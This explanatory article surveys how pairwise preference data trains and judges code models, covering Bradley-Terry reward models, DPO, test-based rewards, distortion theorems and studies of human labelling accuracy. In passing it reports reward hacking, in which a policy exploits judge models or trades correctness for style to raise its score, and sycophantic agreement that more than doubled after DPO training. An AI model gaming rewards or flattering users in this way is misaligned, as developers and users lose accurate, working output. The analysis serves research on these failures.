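# Learning code quality from pairwise preference data: what comparisons can teach about correctness, style and context

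## How comparisons between two programs are used to train and judge code models

Developers use pairwise preference data to train and evaluate code models, the language models that write software. Each preference pair consists of a request, two candidate programs, and a label marking one program as better. Practitioners call the better program "chosen" and the other "rejected". Developers use many thousands of these pairs to train a model to score programs, or to train the code model itself to write programs more like the chosen ones.

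Pairwise comparison came to programming from chatbots. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which poem is better or which explanation is clearer. That description only partly fits programs. A computer can often check whether a function returns the right number, but judging whether the function is pleasant to read or suits the project it will join is closer to judging a poem. Much of the trouble in this field arises because one label has to cover both kinds of judgment.

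### Two programs for one request

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a code model for a function that returns a customer's average order value. The model writes two candidates in the language Python. This is program A:

```python
def average_order_value(orders):
    """Return the mean value of a customer's orders."""
    total = sum(order.amount for order in orders)
    return total / len(orders)
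```

And this is program B:

```python
def average_order_value(o):
    t = 0
    n = 0
    for x in o:
        t = t + x.amount
        n = n + 1
    if n == 0: return 0
    return t / n
```

Program A is short, with descriptive names and a line of documentation stating its purpose. However, it divides by zero and crashes for a customer who has never ordered anything. Program B has one-letter names, no documentation and a hand-written loop, but it returns 0 for that customer.

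The shop's developers also have a rule that they store every amount of money as a whole number of cents, but the rule doesn't appear in either program. Three orders of 1000, 1050 and 1050 cents average 1033.33 cents, and both programs return the fraction.

Which program is better depends on the kind of quality being judged. A program is functionally correct if it does what the request asked on every valid input, and B is better by this measure. Developers usually approximate functional correctness with tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with known answers. Tests can miss errors, so A also passes if none of them uses an empty order list.

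Non-functional quality covers the properties beyond correct output, such as speed, memory use, security, readability and maintainability. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), a project to train scoring models for code, sorts preferences under five criteria, only one of which is functional correctness.

The cents rule is a context-specific requirement. It comes from the project and can't be learned from the two programs alone. Other such requirements come from the surrounding file or the user, and they often go unwritten. The Qwen Team builds training tasks from real changes to public software projects. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the team notes that the intent behind such a change may depend on offline discussions, old project conventions or the maintainers' expectations, and that the written instruction captures only part of it.

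In this pair, B works, A is better written, and both mishandle cents. Whether labels on such pairs can teach a model all of this depends on how much information a single choice records, how often people and models choose correctly, and how their mistakes affect training. It also depends on whether test results, the history of a codebase or written criteria can supply what the choice leaves out.

### From a label to a trained model

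*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard pipeline in three stages. First, developers use supervised fine-tuning to train the model to imitate examples of good answers. Second, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each request, people compare them, and developers use the comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a request and an answer and returns a numerical score. Third, developers use reinforcement learning to train the code-writing model, now called the policy. The policy writes new programs, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring programs more likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to the fine-tuned model. In production, developers repeat this process with new pairs of answers and revised reward models.

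The step from comparisons to scores needs some mathematics, since a label gives only a winner and the reward model must produce a number. Almost everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It assumes that each program has a hidden score r, and that the difference between two scores fixes the probability of preferring one program to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

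The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Two programs with equal scores each have a 0.5 probability of being preferred. A program that scores 1 point higher than the other has a probability of about 0.73, and one that scores 3 points higher has a probability of about 0.95.

Training then looks for scores that make the observed labels probable. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeScaler*, a reward model for code, use the usual loss, meaning the quantity that training tries to make small:

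loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over all pairs

Each score depends on both the request and the program, so the same code can score well for one request and badly for another.

If a half-trained reward model gives program A above a score of 1.5 and program B a score of 0.5, it assigns a probability of 0.73 to A being better. The loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31, if the label marks A as better, and −log(0.27), or about 1.31, if it marks B as better. The size of the correction to the scores equals one minus the probability that the model gave to the labelled winner, so it is 0.27 for a label favouring A and 0.73 for a label favouring B. In the second case, the correction raises B's score and lowers A's.

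The formula doesn't refer to empty lists or variable names, so the reward model has to learn from many pairs which features of a program go together with the label "chosen". A check for empty input may be one of these features if careful annotators ran the code, but if they only glanced at it, neat documentation may predict the label better than such a check.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, by making the chosen program more likely relative to the rejected one.

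Comparisons also have uses outside training. A reward model can pick the best of several candidate programs for a user's request. Zhu and colleagues report that theirs does this about as well as methods that generate and run tests, with a tenth of the delay. A judge model is a language model that reads two programs and picks the better one. Researchers can use it to compare the output of two code models over hundreds of requests. They grade judges and reward models by pairwise accuracy, which is the share of pairs in which the model picks the program that a trusted label marks as better, and guessing scores 50%. On public leaderboards, human visitors make the comparisons instead. Arena, which runs one of these leaderboards, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, according to Lambert.

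### Where the labels come from

*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) defines judging code as choosing between two candidate programs for a given request, optionally by a criterion such as security. Most later work shares this definition. The paper distinguishes three sources for the choice.

Preference labels have traditionally come from people. Human labels are expensive for code, because judging two programs fairly takes an experienced developer who reads both closely and perhaps tries them out. Developers also differ in taste and expertise, which adds noise to the labels even when a machine could measure the quality being judged.

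Judge models cost less and can assess programs that nobody can run. But Liu and colleagues point out that good judgments often depend on costly proprietary models, which have their own biases.

Execution feedback, the information that comes from compiling a program or running it on tests, gives the most reliable labels where it is available. Zhu and colleagues count a program as a positive example if it passes every test for its problem and a negative one if it fails any. For the order-value request, the result depends on which cases the test author thought of. A test with an empty list makes B the chosen program and A the rejected one. Without that test, both programs pass and the method produces no pair.

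The Qwen Team wants a training signal to be easy to produce in bulk, to reflect what the user wanted, and to stay reliable when a model optimizes hard against it. No source does all three well. The team judges that tests are easy to produce in bulk and hold up fairly well under optimization, but cover "only a thin layer of intent". Judge models cover more of the intent, but a policy learns to exploit them as it gets stronger. This is reward hacking, in which the training score rises without any improvement in the quality it was meant to measure. Expert reviewers capture intent and are hard to exploit, but they cannot review millions of programs.

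### Why anyone uses preferences when tests exist

Developers can reasonably train a code model without preference data when a program can check every task. The developers of Mellum 2 did so in the model's final round of training, where every task allowed an unambiguous automatic check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that a reward model would have added noise that could obscure the useful signal. This argument does not cover the large amount of software work that a program cannot check.

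Much code is hard to test because it does not run in isolation. *CoderEval* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that more than 70% of functions in the 100 most popular Java projects and 100 most popular Python projects on GitHub relied on something beyond the language's built-in functions and standard libraries. *DevEval* (2024) reports a similar figure, 73.8% of functions across 500 projects, and those functions had 3.22 dependencies on average. Even the order-value function needs order objects defined elsewhere in the shop's code. To test such a function, someone has to recreate the code and environment it depends on. Liu and colleagues mention programs that need particular hardware or exact software versions that are hard to guess from the code. Paul and colleagues add that training on test results alone limits a model mostly to self-contained programs, which are rare in practice, and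 excludes most code in languages such as Rust, Go and Swift, where the compiler works on whole modules.

The difficulty of running this code is partly an engineering problem, and it is a smaller obstacle now than it was in 2023. The Qwen Team now converts GitHub changes into runnable tasks automatically. Its system restores the project to its state before a bug fix, packs it into a container, and keeps the tests only if they fail without the fix and pass with it.

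Better containers do not remove the other obstacle, which is that tests check almost nothing beyond the behaviour somebody thought to specify. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues that grades each answer by running tests. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the patches that passed. They rejected some over style or the project's own standards, and others because they did not solve the problem or broke something else, so the tests had missed ordinary errors too.

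The agents in METR's study date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had one attempt each, with no chance to respond to a reviewer, so the gap may be smaller for newer models or with feedback. The study also found noise in the maintainers' judgements. METR mixed in human-written patches that the projects had merged, without telling the maintainers which were which, and they accepted only 68% of them. METR's estimate of one half is adjusted for this noise, but a preference label from a single reviewer is not.

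### How current models combine the two signals

Most recent training recipes that use both preferences and tests differ in where they apply each one. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (NVIDIA, 2026) uses both in one stage of reinforcement learning and sends each task to the checker or reward model that fits it. A compiler and a set of tests check solutions to the training set's 2,847 competitive-programming problems, and a program gets a reward of 1 for full credit and 0 for anything less. For conversation, NVIDIA trains a specialised copy of the model. A reward model compares each of the copy's responses with a fixed response from another open model, Gemma 4 31B, and averages the scores over several criteria. A later stage transfers the skills of this copy and other specialists to a single model.

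*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar split for the preceding version, in which tests decide the reward for a software patch and a reward model trained on human comparisons supervises more general behaviour. Under this split, if the tests include an empty order list, program B gets the full reward for the task and program A gets none, despite its neatness.

Olmo 3, a general-purpose model with openly published training data, is fine-tuned, then trained with DPO, and finally trained with reinforcement learning on rewards that a program can verify. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) breaks down the preference data. In 125,000 pairs, a large model wrote the chosen answer and a model about one-fiftieth its size wrote the rejected one. The labels for these pairs depend only on which model wrote each answer, and no judge compared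 the texts. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more came from longer conversations. The developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025), found that the automatically labeled pairs and the judged pairs improved different abilities, so using both worked best. However, in the 7-billion-parameter version, the rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled after DPO, and the later training on verifiable rewards did not remove this tendency.

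The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a code editor company, describes a reward for the coding task itself that depends on correctness, succinctness and conformance to software engineering principles, with additional rewards for coding style and communication. The team also watches for unintended habits in the model and occasionally adds a reward to deal with them. It once found that the model had begun to leave long stretches of its reasoning in code comments.

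## What a choice between two programs can and cannot record

Some problems with preference data come from careless or biased labellers, but others come from the format itself. A perfect labeller would run both programs on every valid input, read them closely, know the project and always pick the one that is better overall, but could still answer only "A" or "B". Such feedback is ordinal, meaning that it puts options in order. Cardinal feedback, such as a mark out of 100 or a price, measures how good each option is.

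One ordinal label doesn't show whether either program is good enough to use, how much better the preferred one is, or why the labeller preferred it. A large collection of labels can provide some of this information, but usually only with assumptions about how labellers choose.

### No zero point

Suppose a code model answers the order-value request with two broken programs. One returns the total instead of the average, and the other crashes on every input. The labeller picks the first, because a programmer could repair it in a minute. That program enters the training data as "chosen", just as a flawless one would.

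The Bradley-Terry formula can't show whether a program is good in absolute terms, because it uses only the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every program for one request wouldn't change any predicted probability. A score of 2 may therefore belong to an excellent program or to the best of a poor batch. This matters when a reward model picks the best of several candidates, because one will always score highest even if all of them are poor.

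Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, measured how often an unacceptable answer was accepted when a scoring model picked the best candidate from a batch. In their experiment on the sentiment of film reviews, these failures more than doubled as the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32. A larger batch gives the scoring model more chances to overrate a bad candidate.

Their remedy is to let labellers reject every candidate. They fix the score of rejection at 0, so an answer's score is the logarithm of the odds that labellers choose it over rejecting everything. An answer that labellers accept four times as often as they reject it scores log 4, about 1.39. A negative score means they would usually reject the answer. A system can then generate candidates in small batches and stop when one scores high enough, or decline to answer if none does. Tuned for caution, this method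 cut the number of unacceptable answers by 70%.

Tests already set an absolute threshold for functional correctness, because a program either passes or fails them. Readability has no comparable threshold, so a "reject both" option would add more information about readability than about correctness.

### No size of difference

A perfect labeller prefers code without a security hole to code with one, and code with a correctly spelt comment to code with a misspelt one. The data records each preference as one win, regardless of how much the difference matters.

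Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training algorithm can always find the best model from data that records only which of two outputs is better, however many comparisons it receives. To apply their proof to code, suppose two versions of a code model differ on only two requests. On the first, version 1 writes checkout code for a shop that handles empty order lists, while version 2's code crashes on them. On the second, version 2 chooses clearer variable names for a script that someone will run once. One developer cares mostly about the checkout and wants version 1, while another cares mostly about the script and wants version 2. They agree on which program is better for each request, so they produce identical labels. Any algorithm trained on those labels must return the same version to both developers, so one of them gets the version they didn't want.

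Training can lower the loss on some comparisons while raising it on others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the prompts ended higher than it began.

A single choice does not record how much better the chosen program is, so the Bradley-Terry model infers this from how often raters choose it. But nearly all raters reject a program with a security hole, and nearly all reject a misspelling, so the model infers a large difference in both cases. Most datasets also compare any given pair only once, so a reward model has to estimate the frequencies by pooling similar pairs.

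The more reliable labellers are, the harder it is to infer from their choices how strongly they prefer one program to another. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that choices no longer reveal the strength of a preference when labellers make no errors. A labeller who never errs picks the better program every time, whether the difference is tiny or enormous.

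### No reason for the choice

In the order-value example, a labeller who puts correctness first prefers program B to program A. This one label doesn't show whether B won for its empty-list check, its short names or its hand-written loop, so training can reinforce any of them. Many varied pairs can separate these features if they don't usually occur together.

A choice between two programs is harder to interpret when labellers apply different standards. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. One of its examples is a chatbot dataset from Anthropic, in which raters judged helpfulness in one part and harmlessness in the other. Once developers merge the parts, a training pair doesn't show which standard the rater applied. A code dataset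 that mixes security reviews with readability reviews has the same problem.

Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide spread is a sign that the standards behind the labels conflict, though it doesn't identify which standard produced any particular label.

### How a score can trade correctness for style

A choice between two programs doesn't record how much better the rater found the chosen one, or why. Both omissions matter when one program works and the other is better written. Suppose, using invented rates, that raters prefer the correct program 85% of the time when two programs differ only in correctness, and the neater program 90% of the time when they differ only in neatness.

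A Bradley-Terry model turns each rate into a score difference by taking its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the rate divided by one minus the rate. Correctness is worth log(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 points, and neatness is worth log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 points. If the score is the sum of these, the four kinds of program have the following scores.

| Program | Score |
|---|---|
| Correct and neat | 3.93 |
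| Wrong and neat | 2.20 |
| Correct and messy | 1.73 |
| Wrong and messy | 0 |

The model ranks the neat, wrong program above the messy, correct one and predicts that raters would choose it 61% of the time, though perhaps no rater ever expressed that preference. The 90% may only mean that neatness is easy to see, while errors take work to find. If so, using the log-odds as a measure of importance confuses how noticeable a quality is with how much it matters.

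A neural reward model can learn from direct comparisons that neatness counts for little in a program that doesn't work, if the data include enough pairs in which raters chose a messy, correct program over a neat, wrong one. Assuming that points for neatness and correctness simply add up causes the most error where such pairs are rare.

Many developers want correctness to be a hard constraint that no amount of other merit can outweigh. An additive score can only approximate this by giving correctness a very large number of points. To give the messy, correct program a 99% chance against the neat, wrong one, correctness must be worth 6.79 points, which means that raters favour correct programs by 891 to 1. If a wrong program had five separate merits worth 2.20 points each, correctness would need odds of 59,049 to 1 to give the correct program even an equal chance.

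Even if breaking a working program lowers the score by 6.79 points, the policy can still sacrifice correctness for neatness, because it maximises its average score over many requests. Making a messy program neat adds 2.20 points, so tidying every messy program raises the average as long as it breaks fewer than about 32 in every 100 programs that used to work.

A gate avoids adding correctness and style together. A program that fails its tests gets no points, and style counts only among the programs that pass. Developers still have to keep the points for style small relative to the points for passing, or the policy can score higher overall by failing slightly more often and writing more polished code when it passes.

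### Requests as voters in an election

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) show in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* that comparisons can mislead training even when the labels are unlimited and free of errors. They assume that post-training, the stages after a model's initial training on huge amounts of text, adds no new abilities. In their account, the model can already do things like write a quick direct solution or check every input, and post-training only changes which of these abilities it uses for each request. In support, they cite findings that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well and that models already show reasoning habits before post-training.

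A model receives far more kinds of request than it can tell apart, so it must send many different requests to the same capability. Zhao and colleagues model this as an election in which requests are the voters and capabilities are the candidates. Each request's ballot ranks the capabilities by how useful their answers are.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training, the usual method, ranks options by the Borda count of these votes, which awards points for each place on a ballot. With three options, first place earns 2 points, second place earns 1 and last place earns 0. The result holds because training stops when each option's predicted average win rate matches its observed one, apart from a small correction, so an option that wins more often must have a higher score. The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons between uniformly random pairs, and freedom to give each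 option any score.

Zhao and colleagues construct an election with three requests in which the most useful candidate loses. In a version for code, three programmers ask for a customer's average order value in the same words. The first two only look up customers who have placed orders, while the third mostly looks up new customers who haven't. A shortcut method divides without checking for an empty list. A specialised method handles new customers perfectly and everyone else wrongly. A careful method covers every case but needs some extra code. The table rates the usefulness of each method's program from 0 to 1.

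| Method | Request 1 | Request 2 | Request 3 | Total usefulness | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |

The careful method is the most useful overall, but it never comes first, and the shortcut wins the count. The shortcut beats each of the other two on two of the three requests, so it would also win a majority vote. No other way of counting the answers can solve this, because the labeller would give the same answers if the careful method's usefulness were only 0.1 on every request, which would make it the worst of the three.

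Zhao and colleagues think something similar happens to backtracking, a model's habit of stopping to recheck and correct its reasoning. For each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, they selected two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human annotator, preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. When both answers are correct, a comparison records the drawback of rechecking but not its benefit. Annotators could undervalue a check for empty input in the same way, since it only adds length to a program whose users never supply an empty list.

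### What the theorems prove and assume

Zhao and colleagues measure the loss by distortion, which is the average usefulness of the best model post-training could have produced divided by the average usefulness of the model it did produce. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and in the table above it is 2.6/2.0, or 1.3. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that distortion depends jointly on the kind of feedback, the rule for combining it and the range of models to choose from.

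Under Theorem 3.3, for any pretrained model and any training algorithm that learns only from error-free comparisons, there is some measure of usefulness for which the distortion is at least of order √m, where m is the number of capabilities. The theorem requires far more distinct requests than capabilities or internal representations, so that the model cannot route each request individually. The bound holds even if usefulness lies between 0 and 1 and adds up to 1 across the capabilities for each request. It doubles when the number of capabilities quadruples, but it leaves out a constant factor, so 100 capabilities don't imply exactly a tenfold loss.

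To prove this, Zhao and colleagues sort the requests into groups that the model can't distinguish, and rank a different capability first for each group. The rankings alone determine what the trained model will do. They then find groups for which the model rarely uses the top-ranked capability, and make that capability extremely useful without changing any ranking.

In Theorem 3.4, the labeller makes random errors, choosing each program with a probability proportional to its usefulness. A program with a usefulness of 0.8 then beats one with 0.2 in 80% of comparisons. The lower bound on distortion is now of order m, again with far more requests than capabilities and with usefulness between 0 and 1. Theorem 3.4 also drops the condition that usefulness adds up to 1, so some requests can matter much more than others, and the larger bound therefore doesn't mean that random errors do harm.

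Both theorems concern the worst case. They show that a damaging objective exists for every model, but not how often real objectives resemble it. Zhao and colleagues ran their experiments on mathematics and reasoning, not on code.

Random errors can also reveal how strong a preference is, if they follow the usual Bradley-Terry formula. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, explain that many repeated comparisons by one person would recover the differences in usefulness and bring the distortion down to 1. They concentrate on a harder case, in which many people with different tastes each make one comparison. The worst-case distortion of the best possible method is then

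(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

where β measures how consistently people choose what they find more useful. For β = 5 this is about 2.5, and it doesn't grow with the number of options. It does grow with β, so more consistent choosers allow a larger worst-case loss.

The standard pipeline, which trains a reward model and then uses it for reinforcement learning, does worse than this. Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion can grow exponentially with β when training must keep the policy close to its starting point. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, defend the pipeline as "a decent utilitarian aligner". They analyse a version that limits extreme rewards and focus on the mismatch between the answers people compared and those the model gave before this training.

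Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on errors being informative. A developer would have to know exactly how the error rate depends on the strength of a preference, and Theorem 3.4 shows that the problem returns when that relationship takes a different but natural form.

Treating success as binary avoids part of the problem. If a program either works or fails, and the labeller may declare a tie, every other label means that the preferred program works and the other fails. Suppose the labeller in the election treats any difference of 0.2 or less as a tie. On every request, the careful method then ties with the best method and beats the third. If each tie is worth half a point, the careful method scores 4.5, the shortcut 3 and the specialised method 1.5. Tests produce this kind of label for functional correctness, although a tie doesn't show whether both programs work or both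 fail. Zhao and colleagues expect the approach to suit only a narrow set of problems, because it discards finer differences in quality.

A few cardinal labels help more widely. *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain* (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, 2019) proves that a voting rule can keep distortion below a constant if each voter supplies a ranking and on the order of (log m)² numerical values. Each request counts as a voter here, so every request needs some numerical values. With only one value per voter, distortion can still grow in proportion to m, according to *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021). The guarantee also assumes that voters report the values accurately, a strong assumption for a quality such as readability.

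### When no set of scores fits the labels

A careful labeller can also produce labels that no Bradley-Terry model can match. Suppose the labeller compares three programs in pairs on speed, readability and memory use, and each time picks the program that wins on at least two of these criteria.

| Program | Speed | Readability | Memory use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | worst | best | middle |
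| C | middle | worst | best |

A labeller might always prefer program B to A, C to B, and A to C. If each pair appears equally often in the data, the best-fitting scores for the three programs are equal. The reward model then predicts a 50% chance of each choice, even though the labeller always makes the same one.

Even without a cycle, the Bradley-Terry model makes strong predictions about pairs that nobody has compared. In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) give an example. If raters prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry implies that they prefer A to C about 77.8% of the time, whether or not real raters would. They also prove that any evaluation of a model based on pairwise data alone must be a form of win rate, so any claim about a code model's average quality needs a further assumption.

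Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what training recovers when Bradley-Terry is wrong. With enough data, it converges to the Bradley-Terry model with the smallest average mismatch in the probabilities for the pairs that people compared. They tested this on artificial data, raising the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points when the data followed Bradley-Terry, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 points when the data violated it, although the scores settled just as well.

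*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the reward model closest to people's preferences also depends on which pairs they compared. A developer who collects candidate programs from a different code model can therefore end up with a different reward model, even if the labellers' preferences stay the same.

Pukdee and colleagues identify one way of building data that always fits Bradley-Terry. For each request, the developer draws the chosen program from one source and, independently, the rejected program from another. The learned score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the first source writes the program and the probability that the second does, so it measures which source the program resembles. Many of the Olmo 3 pairs have this structure, with a large model writing the chosen answer and a small model writing the rejected one. A reward model that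 fitted those pairs perfectly would measure how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given answer, which tracks quality only as far as the large model writes better answers.

This independence fails when someone makes the chosen program by repairing the rejected one, as in a bug fix. Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may then fit the data poorly. Their mathematics doesn't rule out a good fit for some edited pairs, so the warning is a reason to check the fit.

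Pairs of this kind can also leave programs poorly connected. If a developer compares each program only with its own repaired version, the reward model can relate one pair to another only through features they share. Pukdee and colleagues found signs that such links matter in chat data. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, one of the four. Two safety datasets had wide score gaps but weak links to the test comparisons, and their models were 74.0% and 74.8% accurate. The SHP dataset had narrower gaps and much stronger links, and its model reached 78.4%. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs had the highest accuracy, 82.2%.

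### Ties, grades and prices

Developers sometimes collect more than a binary choice and then discard the extra detail. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) describe in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* how annotators for Meta's Llama 3 language model chose among four grades, from "marginally better" to "significantly better". The developers merged the top two grades for training and dropped the rest.

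The preference model needs to represent ties, and so does the data. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows that a model without ties gives a biased estimate of preference strength. Adding tied pairs to the training data for ordinary DPO doesn't solve this, and it made the trained model worse in the translation and summarisation experiments of *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024). Models trained with two DPO variants that give ties an explicit probability didn't get worse, and they became better at distinguishing ties from clear preferences.

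Graded labels need a definition for each grade. Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. In their experiments, finer grades produced more accurate reward models than binary labels, and a moderate share of tied pairs also helped. But grades defined this way measure how many people agree, not how much better the answer is, so a program that everyone prefers for a correctly spelt comment would get the top grade.

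*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats each grade as a range of score differences and learns the boundaries from the data. For example, "slightly better" might cover differences between 0.2 and 1, and "better" those between 1 and 2.5. Earlier methods set such numbers by hand. Llama 2's developers, for instance, tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for their four grades. The reward models with learned boundaries matched or beat the hand-set methods. On new pairs, the predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's about 85% of the time.

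Whitfill and Slocum object that grades have an order but no reliable spacing, since a mark of 1 out of 5 isn't one-fifth as good as a mark of 5. They use money instead, and had five labellers state how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one in more than 25,000 pairs. The labellers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing an answer. In one pair, the question asked for common data structures and the worse answer was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the recorded value of the better answer was 6.34. In another, both answers were accurate but one was more formal and informative, and the recorded value was 0.13.

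A model trained on these values gave the preferred answer about as often as a model trained with DPO (51.6% against 51.1%). It did so more often than the DPO model when the preferred answer was better in substance (47.2% against 44.8%), but less often when that answer was better only in style (55.6% against 66.7%).

The labellers were comparing chat answers, and they never had to pay what they offered. Prices for code are harder to state because they depend on the project. A shop loses far more money when a crash on an empty order list happens in its checkout than when it happens in a script that someone runs once. A labeller who sees only the two programs doesn't know where the code will run.

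## How accurately people choose the better program, and how training exploits their errors

Unlike the perfect labeller described above, real developers make mistakes, so some of the labels in a preference dataset are wrong. A policy trained on those labels may learn to produce the faults that people overlook. For code, the evidence that people choose wrongly is much stronger than the evidence that training exploits their mistakes.

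### Human choices checked against known answers

Liu and colleagues measured human accuracy while building CodePrefBench, a benchmark of 1,364 pairs of programs. They recruited 18 software developers and had three of them judge each pair. Two-thirds of the developers had computer science degrees, and 95% had more than two years of programming experience. 43% rated their own Python skills as advanced, and the rest rated theirs as intermediate.

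For 1,219 of the pairs, the reference label comes from testing, measuring or scanning the code rather than from anyone's opinion. Each correctness pair sets a human-written solution against a model-written one that failed at least one of a large set of tests. In the efficiency pairs, both programs work, and the better one uses fewer processor instructions on a demanding input. For the security pairs, the researchers took code in which a security scanner had found a weakness, had GPT-4o repair it, and rescanned it to confirm the repair. They kept only pairs with a clear difference, so "equal" was never the right answer.

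The study scored the majority answer of the three developers and gave half a point when the developers couldn't decide which program was better. It also reported the share of undecided answers, so readers can calculate how often the majority was wrong rather than undecided.

| Quality | Pairs | Right choice | Undecided | Wrong choice | Reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 660 | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 84.9% |
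| Efficiency | 352 | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% | 74.9% |
| Security | 207 | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% | 59.7% |

The developers called 73.9% of the pairs equally secure, and when they did choose, they were right about 87% of the time. Their low security score of 59.7% therefore comes mostly from undecided pairs, not wrong choices. On efficiency they made a choice far more often and picked the slower program in one pair out of five. Those errors are arguably worse for training, because dataset builders usually drop undecided pairs but keep wrong choices. A reward model trained on these labels would learn little about security, but it would learn some wrong preferences about speed.

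Liu and colleagues suspect that general programmers lack the specialist knowledge to judge security. Several language models chose correctly on more than 95% of the same pairs, so the differences were detectable. In one pair, both programs looked up a running process by its number. One passed the number through the system's command shell, so an attacker could enter a file-deleting command instead and the shell would run it. The other avoided the shell, but all three developers preferred the unsafe version.

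When the developers misjudged correctness, they had mostly missed a detail. One task asked for a count of lower-case letters with odd character codes, and all three developers overlooked the words "lower-case". In another pair, one program failed only when the input was zero, and the developers couldn't tell the two apart. Program A in the order-value example has the same sort of fault, since it crashes when the order list is empty.

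These are majority votes, whereas much preference data has only one rater per pair. A majority accuracy of 85% would mean that each of the three developers was right about 75% of the time if they made mistakes independently and never declared a tie, or 85% of the time if they always made the same mistakes. The lower-case example shows that their mistakes sometimes coincided, so a single developer's accuracy on correctness is probably between these two figures.

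### Confidence, time and cost

None of the developers reported low confidence in any category. They rated their confidence "very high" for 31.8% of correctness judgements, 19.2% of security judgements and 11.3% of efficiency judgements, and "high" for the rest. Liu and colleagues were surprised that developers were more confident about security than about efficiency but scored lower on it. This mismatch disappears when undecided pairs are excluded. When developers chose one program over the other, they were right 93% of the time on correctness, 87% on security and 78% on efficiency, the same order as their confidence. But they were also confident when they called two programs equally secure and the scanner had found a weakness in one of them, so filtering out low-confidence labels would not have removed these errors or any other labels.

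Developers spent an average of 7.8 minutes on each task, and about one task in a hundred took longer than 26 minutes. They spent 6.8 minutes on correctness and about 9 on efficiency and security, but the extra time didn't make up for the extra difficulty. Three developers judged each pair, which took 23.4 minutes in total. Liu and colleagues estimate the cost at $6.1 per pair using California's minimum wage, but experienced developers earn far more. Even at the minimum wage, labelling the roughly 260,000 preference pairs used for Olmo 3 this way would cost about $1.6 million.

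The remaining 145 pairs in the benchmark have no objective answer. To build them, the researchers sampled eight solutions to each of 309 programming tasks from the model DeepSeek V2 and selected the two that differed most in their text. Developers picked the program they would rather use, or skipped the pair if they had no preference. Removing ties and conflicting votes left 47% of the tasks. This part of the study is the closest to ordinary preference collection, where nobody tells raters which quality to judge, and more than half of the pairs produced no agreed label. The pairs that were kept are the ones on which developers agree most easily, so they make human preferences look more uniform than they are.

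### Wrong code that reviewers accept

The CodePrefBench study dates from 2024, but newer work supports a similar conclusion. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result has some required property. For the order-value function, an assertion might check that the average is no larger than the largest order. The participants saw a working function and a model-written assertion about it, and judged whether the assertion was correct.

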